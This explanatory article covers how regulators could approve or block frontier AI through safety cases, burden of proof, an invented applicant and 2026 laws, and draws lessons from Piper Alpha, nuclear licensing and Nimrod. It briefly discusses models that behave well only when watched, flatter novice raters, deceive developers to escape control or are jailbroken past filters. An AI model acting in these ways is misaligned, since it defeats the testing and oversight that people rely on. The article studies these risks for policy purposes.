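# How a regulator could approve or block advanced AI: safety cases, safety culture and information security

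## What would a regulator have to judge before approving an advanced AI system?

Under prior approval, a company may not sell or use a product until a public authority has agreed that it is safe enough. Governments apply this rule to new medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed it for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, often called frontier AI). *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for a US regulator of this kind, records that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment.

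A regulator would have to judge both the model and the company that built it. Technical evidence covers what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Organisational evidence covers whether an employee who finds a fault can delay a launch, whether an intruder could copy the model, and who responds when something goes wrong.

### Terms

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are advanced AI, but a chess program is not, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Lawmakers have needed a cruder test, mostly the amount of computation used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold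 at 10²⁶.

The applicant would be the developer, the company that trains the system. OpenAI and Anthropic are developers, but a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one of their models is not.

Training produces model weights, an enormous set of numbers, stored as one computer file, that determine how the model behaves. As *Certified Safe* points out, anyone who copies the file is in the same position as a company that paid for the training, and can run the model without the monitoring and filters of the developer's own service. Information security means protecting weights, code and secrets against theft, tampering and misuse by insiders. For example, a developer could require a second person's consent before any employee moves the weights off its servers.

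*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Deployment can be external, as when a company opens a new chatbot to the public, or internal, as when its own engineers use the model to write company code for weeks before any customer sees it. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover those weeks. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for more examination of models before both kinds of deployment.

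A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and limiting the risks of all its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, lists levels of capability at which the company must tighten its security and its controls on use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. In a very short one, a developer might argue that it can safely offer a model through its website because tests show that the model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. To turn a framework into a safety case, a developer must prove that it followed the framework and, Buhl and colleagues insist, also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

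Safety culture means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when it competes with other aims. For example, it affects whether a tester who finds a fault the week before a launch reports it or has learned to keep quiet, and whether the company then delays the launch. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

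### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress shifted the burden of proof to drug companies in 1938 by requiring them to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

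Even then the burden shifted only partly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to refuse a drug, and if it was overloaded and missed the deadline, the drug could be sold. In 1962, after a second disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs worked.

Most enacted AI law still leaves the burden with government. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Mandatory testing alone does not shift the burden. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, June 2026) defends a House bill under which independent verifiers would examine the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general would have to go to court to block it. Under the MONITOR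 Act, a Senate bill, the developer would instead need approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime.

The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Specialists might spend two months trying and failing to get a model to help design a weapon, yet be unable to tell whether a better-funded team would fail too. With that same result, the model would go on sale if the government had to show it was dangerous, but stay off the market if the developer had to show it was safe. Inconclusive findings are likely to be common because nobody yet understands the inner workings of these models well, and the burden of proof would then decide a large share of applications.

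One argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they know most about their own systems. A company that can sell until someone proves danger has little reason to look for it, whereas a company that needs approval has to produce data that will convince a sceptic. Another argument is that a system may have avoided disaster only by luck. After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote about the erosion of its seals, which engineers had seen on earlier flights. The seals were not behaving as designed, and Feynman refused to treat the survival of those flights as reassurance while nobody fully understood the fault. Similarly, the fact that an AI model has so far caused no disaster is little reassurance while nobody fully understands how it works.

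Requiring developers to prove safety also has a drawback: they will sometimes have to hold back a harmless and useful product. *Certified Safe* favours requiring approval, but acknowledges that critics have long blamed such regimes for slowing innovation and that compliance could become too expensive for small firms. It also raises the concern that a slow regulator might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. These objections are relevant to how widely the requirement should apply and how quickly the regulator must respond, but they are weaker reasons to approve the most dangerous systems on inconclusive evidence.

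### The "Affirmative safety" proposal

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of evidence in a single proposal. The regulator would name the categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each, for example 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons (an illustrative figure, with no time period specified). The developer would then have to show that its activities stay below every limit. "Affirmative" means that the burden of proof is on the developer, so a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

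Wasil and colleagues sort technical evidence into three kinds. One is behavioural evidence, which concerns what the model outputs. It includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and it becomes more convincing with more numerous and varied tests. They also describe a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice trains a model on a task by rating its answers. An expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to give answers that a novice would believe. The novice stands in for future human supervisors, who may have to oversee systems that know more than they do.

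A model may behave well in a behavioural test because it has recognised the test. Cognitive evidence therefore concerns what happens inside the model. In the trial that Wasil and colleagues propose, a developer might receive 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they detect that someone is watching. All 100 give the same answers on the chosen inputs. The developer has to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone, and do so repeatedly in different settings. No developer could have met this standard in 2024 because, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge, research on the internals of neural networks had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

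Developmental evidence concerns how the system was built. Wasil and colleagues deal almost entirely with "safe-by-design" systems, whose builders could prove mathematically that the model, its code or its hardware stays within certain bounds, but few such proofs existed for any advanced system. More ordinary records, such as what data went into training and which behaviour the training rewarded, would also count as developmental evidence, but the proposal does not develop them. An applicant in 2024 would therefore have had to rely mainly on behavioural tests.

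The organisational half, which the paper calls "operational practices", also has three parts:

- **Information security.** A developer would show that it can protect its weights. The paper's model is a promise that Anthropic made in 2023, not to develop systems above a certain level of danger until ordinary criminals were unlikely to be able to steal the weights and states could not do so without significant expense.
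- **Safety culture.** The paper borrows its method from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends teams of outside experts to nuclear plants. They watch procedures, read documents, interview and survey staff, and go through past decisions. An AI regulator could ask for a sufficiently high score from a similar independent assessment.
- **Emergency response.** OpenAI's framework already let its safety researchers take urgent warnings straight to the company's leaders. *Affirmative safety* would extend the chain to government officials, and would add procedures for halting an experiment or cutting off access to a model.

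The paper only sketches this part in a few paragraphs, and it puts a full list of organisational factors "outside the scope". It also gives no method for weighing the two halves against each other. Ideally, a regulator would look at both and determine whether the developer is managing the risks sufficiently, but the paper doesn't explain what to do about a company with excellent test results and poor security. Adding up scores for the two would be a mistake in that case, because tests of a model behind the company's filters don't show whether a stolen copy would be harmless without them. A poor safety culture can also undermine the technical evidence, because the developer usually runs the tests and chooses which results to send.

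### One application, from submission to monitoring

Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a new model and wants to let its own engineers use it and to sell access through a website. The procedure in this example follows the sequence that Buhl and colleagues set out for safety cases, in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. It adds the inspections and later checks that drug and aviation regulators carry out.

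Larkfield applies for approval after training, which would be too late under some proposals. *Certified Safe* would require a first approval before training, because a trained model can be stolen even if it is never released. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments could introduce such a requirement in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission.

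Larkfield submits a safety case that sets out its objectives, arguments and evidence, and the scope within which they hold. Its central claim is that the model is not capable enough to help an untrained person make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack. The claim allows for one year of improvement in the techniques people use to get more out of a model, after which Larkfield must write a new case. A second file on the company contains a security audit, a staff survey, an emergency plan and a list of past launches with the warnings that preceded them.

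**Review.** The regulator's staff start by assuming that the system is unsafe unless Larkfield convinces them otherwise. They check each claim against the evidence for it, and they hire an outside assessor to repeat the most important tests. An FDA team has 6 to 10 months for a comparable review of a drug. That would be a long wait in AI, where even in 2024 a new generation of models arrived every one to two years.

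A reviewer notices that Larkfield ran its biology tests on a version of the model from six weeks before the end of training, so Larkfield repeats them on the finished model. Another reviewer asks what happens if customers train the model further on their own data. Larkfield has no good answer, so it removes that service from the application, which narrows the safety case.

Inspectors spend several days at the company. They interview testers without their managers present and compare the testers' accounts with the minutes of launch meetings. The security audit listed 12 people with access to the weights, but the inspectors find 40 in the access logs. In an unannounced drill, the engineer on night duty cannot find out who is authorized to shut the model down.

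**Decision.** The regulator can approve the application for the stated use, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Here it approves the application on the condition that Larkfield cuts access to the weights back to 12 people, passes a second drill before launch and keeps the model on its own servers. To refuse, the regulator would have needed to find only that Larkfield had failed to make its case, not that the model was dangerous. Larkfield could then have applied again with better evidence.

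**Monitoring.** The regulator has to keep monitoring a system after approving it, because users find new uses and safeguards become outdated. Five months after the launch, outside researchers publish a trick that gets past Larkfield's filters and reveals an ability that the tests had missed. This makes the central claim of the safety case false, so the regulator withdraws its approval, and Larkfield has to switch off the service until it can submit a new case. The US aviation regulator used a similar power in 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had checked them. For AI, such an order works only on copies that the developer still controls. If someone had stolen the weights during those five months, the order would have shut down Larkfield's service, but the stolen copy could have kept running.

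## Can any government block an AI release today?

As of early December 2026, no government runs a procedure like the one Larkfield went through, but several can stop a release. China can refuse to allow a chatbot's public release. The European Commission can press a developer to withdraw a model already on sale. The United States has no law requiring approval, but in June 2026 the government forced one company's best models offline and persuaded another to restrict a launch. California, New York and Illinois can demand information and punish companies that withhold it. The United Kingdom relies on testing that developers agree to.

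### How Washington blocked two models in June 2026

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

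The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Giving a foreign employee in California access to a controlled technology can count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known US use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

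The government's letter gave few details about its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also pointed to thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the letter contained little against which to check its account. The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

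While those restrictions were in force, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied. Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The request had no stated legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused, because federal officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the Anthropic models they had just restricted.

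Export control is a poor substitute for a safety law because it regulates who receives a technology, regardless of what the technology might do. It gives the government no obvious way to stop a developer from running a dangerous model internally if its staff are all American. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut the systems down. The bill would require developers to build in a guaranteed way to shut down their models.

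### The voluntary review and the September accord

Also in June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit their most powerful models for a voluntary 30-day government review before launch. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that much of the process was confidential. CBS News reported in September that the government had finalised its testing framework in August. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. They also did not know whether a company that took part could still share its model with a foreign government, as Anthropic had done with the British institute.

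Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning it works like a licence requirement although no statute creates one. The White House told CNBC in July that it does not approve releases. That is legally correct, since a company may decline the review and launch anyway. But any company that does so knows the Commerce Department took a rival's models offline with a single letter. Hashim and colleagues take a similar view to Conner's, describing a Senate licensing bill as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

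On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the administration had then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies published them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

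These commitments cover how a company organises itself, which the debate about testing tends to neglect. They are also weak. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that they remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and release a new model the next day.

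### The proposals before Congress

Members of Congress were considering three major proposals in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** is the only one of the three built around licensing. Independent verification organisations would do the evaluations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September, he had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

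**The FRONTIER Act** relies more on companies' own safety frameworks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

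The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how such a system would work in detail. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill then sorts developers by size over the previous three years:

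- A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The framework must cover the security of model weights and explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally as well as whether to release it.
- A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. In addition, a verifier licensed by the government would assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards are good enough.

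Under the FRONTIER test, safeguards are "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. *Affirmative safety* would instead set a maximum probability for each kind of harm. A model expected to bring great medical advances could pass the FRONTIER test with a level of risk that a fixed limit would rule out.

The text also lets the regulator raise, but not lower, the amount of training computation at which the rules start to apply. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law.

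The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the gap between the two at seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. Some definitions became stricter. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's list of reportable incidents left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but the July bill includes them.

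**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also provides for limits on how fast a company's models may gain capabilities and for a required level of human oversight. Together, these two provisions could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

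*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes an emergency power to halt models, for use only in cases of "serious and immediate danger". This power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, routine testing would begin around September 2028, after several more generations of models.

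Anthropic has written its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models, and would have to report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, which has drawbacks that bear on who should do the reviewing.

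Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. Its draft would provide one, but the word "imminent" means the government could seldom use it before the danger was acute. Suppose evaluators find that a new model gives novices expert help in making a virus, but nobody knows of a person planning to use it that way. A licensing regime would require the developer to show that its safeguards make the model safe enough to sell, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a mass-casualty event was imminent. The developer's lawyers could dispute that while the model stayed on sale.

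The draft would also override some state AI laws, as would a Senate draft that Reuters reported in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. It would also give AI companies a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state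 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives officials some information about unreleased models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official has the power to stop a launch.

New York came closer to a blocking rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law that AEI groups with these two.

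CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in US state bills and elsewhere, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is no such consensus on who should judge whether a framework is strict enough. Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can punish it for breaking them but not for setting them too high.

### Europe, China and the United Kingdom

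The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A developer whose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

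The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, either through the developer's interface or by examining its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require approval before release. The Commission has to find a reason to act, usually after the model is on the market, so it still bears most of the burden of proof. The Act largely does not cover purely internal use.

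The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter comes closer than the Act to requiring a safety case. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They also agree not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. The chapter also covers security and, briefly, a healthy risk culture. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused. The AI Office can question a report, but a developer can launch its model without waiting for the Office's approval.

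Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, the regulator can hold up a service by not accepting its filing.

The assessment deals mainly with content. A 2024 Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The risks listed in the standard include subversion of state power, discrimination and infringement of privacy. A model could pass and still be able to help with a sophisticated cyberattack, because the test was designed for a different purpose. The 2023 rules also exempt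 companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they do not control internal deployment.

The United Kingdom has no statute on advanced AI, although the government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests models before release when developers agree to give it access. It was among the organisations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If the institute found a serious danger, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it has no legal power to delay the release.

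### The schemes compared

The table separates measures in force, commitments companies have agreed to, and proposals from legislators or companies. "Culture" includes evidence about governance, since these schemes usually don't cover safety culture more directly.

| Scheme | Status | Who decides | Who must prove what | Evidence requested | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Law | Commerce Department | No published safety standard; government acts on national-security grounds | None specified | Access by foreign nationals, including employees |
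| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Developer, after a federal review | Unpublished | Technical tests; details unpublished | None in law |
| September accord | Voluntary | Developer | Developer reports on its own commitments | Technical controls; culture through safety teams, audits and board review | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Law; New York's from January 2027 | Developer | Developer discloses; state must prove a violation | Technical risk assessments, governance, and weight security in California | None |
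| EU AI Act | Law | Developer first, then European Commission | Developer assesses and reduces risk; Commission must justify intervening | Technical and security; culture through the voluntary Code | Release, mostly afterwards; internal use largely outside |
| China's 2023 rules | Law | Cyberspace Administration | Developer shows that the service meets content and data rules | Technical, mainly content tests | Public launch; not internal use |
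| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Developer | No duty to prove safety | Technical, including tests of safeguards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Commerce regulator | Developer must obtain approval | Evaluation by independent verifiers | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Developer, with a Commerce regulator able to intervene | Largest developers show verifiers that risks are acceptable (July text) | Technical, governance and weight security (July text) | Dangerous models |
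| SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Commerce regulator | Developer meets government standards | Government tests, plus human oversight | Release, with tests before internal use and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | Commerce Department | Government shows a foreseeable, imminent risk | Periodic evaluation of company and model | Release or use, above a high threshold |

Among the measures in force, only China's requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before a public launch, and that requirement has little to do with catastrophic risk. The American order was the only one that applied to employees inside a developer, and it did so based on their nationality. The SAFE AI Act would change the current situation most, because it would bring in evaluators before the developer's own engineers start using a model.

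### Prior approval or disclosure?

Supporters of prior approval argue that disclosure comes too late when harm is irreversible. A regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot, but it cannot recall a virus that someone has made with the chatbot's help, or model weights that someone has stolen or a developer has published for anyone to download.

Disclosure also works only if somebody can act on what the company discloses. Under SB 53, a developer could report that its tests did not settle whether a model could help to build a weapon, and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed it. In a letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies argue that the federal government should set binding standards, because transparency will keep falling short without them. They add that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If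 so, even a regulator with the power to act would lack some of the information it needed.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a regulator needs evidence before it can license anything sensibly. A November 2026 "trust but verify" report from the Carnegie Endowment takes this position. The argument is strong but limited. Drug regulators can ask for a clinical trial because researchers know how to run and interpret one. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will deceive its operators. If a law made today's tests the condition for approval, developers would train their models to pass them, and a certificate might mean little. Published frameworks, incident reports and outside audits would show which tests predict trouble, and Congress could then write the standard.

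The two sides disagree about how to treat a new model while the tests are still poor. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for frequent, limited harms such as bad financial advice, because incidents will accumulate quickly and a company can correct its product. The case for waiting is much weaker when the first incident could kill thousands of people, because some of the missing data would come from disasters. Near misses can supply some of that data, but only if companies report them honestly and someone verifies the reports. A government could also gather evidence through disclosure for most models while requiring approval for the few that might cause mass casualties.

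Critics of licensing mainly fear delay. OpenAI objected in June that keeping advanced models from ordinary users and security specialists leaves critical infrastructure more exposed to attack. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because no company can prevent every jailbreak. That is a good argument against requiring perfection, but a weaker one against a rule based on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible.

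Delay also depends on the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers requiring pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A shortage of testers would hold back harmless products if the law kept each model off the market until CAISI had finished, but it would let dangerous ones through if the law allowed release at a deadline, as the 1938 drug law did.

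The fear of secrecy has become more concrete since June, because under the current American arrangement a developer can lose access to its market for reasons the public cannot examine, and competitors cannot learn from the decision what to do differently. A licensing statute could require published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal, but some test questions would have to stay secret because they would help a weapon-maker. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a warning from the industry group NetChoice that audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets, and a reply from AI safety groups that doing without independent verifiers would be riskier.

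Much of this objection applies to approval without a statute, which is what the United States has now. The government was able to block Anthropic without a licensing law, and because there was no such law, the company had no published test to pass and no deadline for the government's decision.

Critics also expect licensing to protect incumbents, which can better afford compliance and already have years of contact with federal testers. The partner-by-partner approval of GPT-5.6 went further, because officials also chose which customers could have the model first. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers are one answer to the concern about incumbents, since they spare small firms the most expensive duties, but they also leave a gap. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would not count as "very large" under the July text, so no licensed verifier would assess it. This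 could happen with a company that sells little and keeps its most capable model for its own research.

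## What have other industries learned from approving by safety case?

The American bills leave open much of what a developer would have to write down to win approval. British regulators of oil platforms and nuclear sites have required safety cases for decades, and other countries have copied the approach. But a British safety case for a military aircraft missed the fault that later destroyed it.

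### Piper Alpha and the move away from detailed rules

On 6 July 1988 a maintenance crew on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and did not finish the job before the shift ended. The night crew did not know the valve was missing. When another pump failed, they started this one, and it leaked a light liquid fuel that caught fire. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. A metal plate inserted in the pipework would have isolated the pump and prevented the disaster, according to JPT's *Process safety thirty years after Piper Alpha disaster*.

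Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, put much of the blame on safety management. The platform had no procedure for shift handovers, and workers often ignored the permit system that should have told them which equipment was out of use, as he recalled at a 2013 conference covered in Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*.

British offshore law had relied on detailed technical rules. A rule can require a particular kind of fire pump, and an inspector can check that the pump is there. It is much harder to write a rule that lets an inspector check whether the night shift knows what the day shift has taken apart. Regulators also tend to write rules in response to past accidents. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that this does nothing to anticipate new kinds of failure, which become the main concern as systems grow more complex and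 less like their predecessors.

Cullen's report made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. The central one was that each operator should submit a safety case identifying the installation's major hazards and showing that the operator had made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This means a company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The government also moved enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator.

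An offshore installation in British waters may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). HSE had accepted one for every installation by November 1995. Operators had by then spent about £1 billion on upgrades, according to an estimate in Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. Australia, New Zealand and the EU countries with offshore oil and gas have since adopted safety cases based on the British model (Drilling Contractor, 2018).

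### How a British nuclear site licence works

A company that wants to build or run a nuclear power station in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Three companies hold licences for the country's nuclear power stations, and the law makes them primarily responsible for safety, according to the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*.

Each licence carries the same 36 conditions. One covers the company's whole process for producing safety cases. According to ONR guidance, others require a safety case at particular stages, including construction, the first tests of a new plant, operation, later modifications and decommissioning. The company must also review its safety cases periodically.

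The company writes the case and has to test it before asking the regulator to rely on it. Peer reviewers check that the company has identified the hazards properly and that its assumptions meet accepted criteria. Where necessary, people independent of the work assess the case separately. ONR expects the most important cases to go to the company's nuclear safety committee as well.

ONR's inspectors then assess the case. They can set a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until ONR gives written consent. For example, ONR can require a company to submit a safety case for a new plant and get consent before operating it. The company cannot get past a hold point by submitting a long document and waiting for a deadline to expire.

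The power station planned at Sizewell C, on England's east coast, shows that this approval depends on more than engineering. In 2022 ONR withheld a licence because of unresolved questions about the shareholders' agreement and land ownership. It granted the licence after the company settled both, but the company still needed permission to start nuclear construction, according to BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*.

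### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire-extinguishing system.

The Ministry of Defence had received a safety case for the aircraft 18 months earlier. The safety case had taken almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

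*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a talk to a conference of nuclear engineers, describes how the ministry outsourced the Nimrod safety case to BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer. None of the crews and engineers who flew and maintained the aircraft took part, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. BAE presented the case as finished in a PowerPoint session, and the ministry signed it off. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", according to the summary of the Review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those that nobody had dealt with properly.

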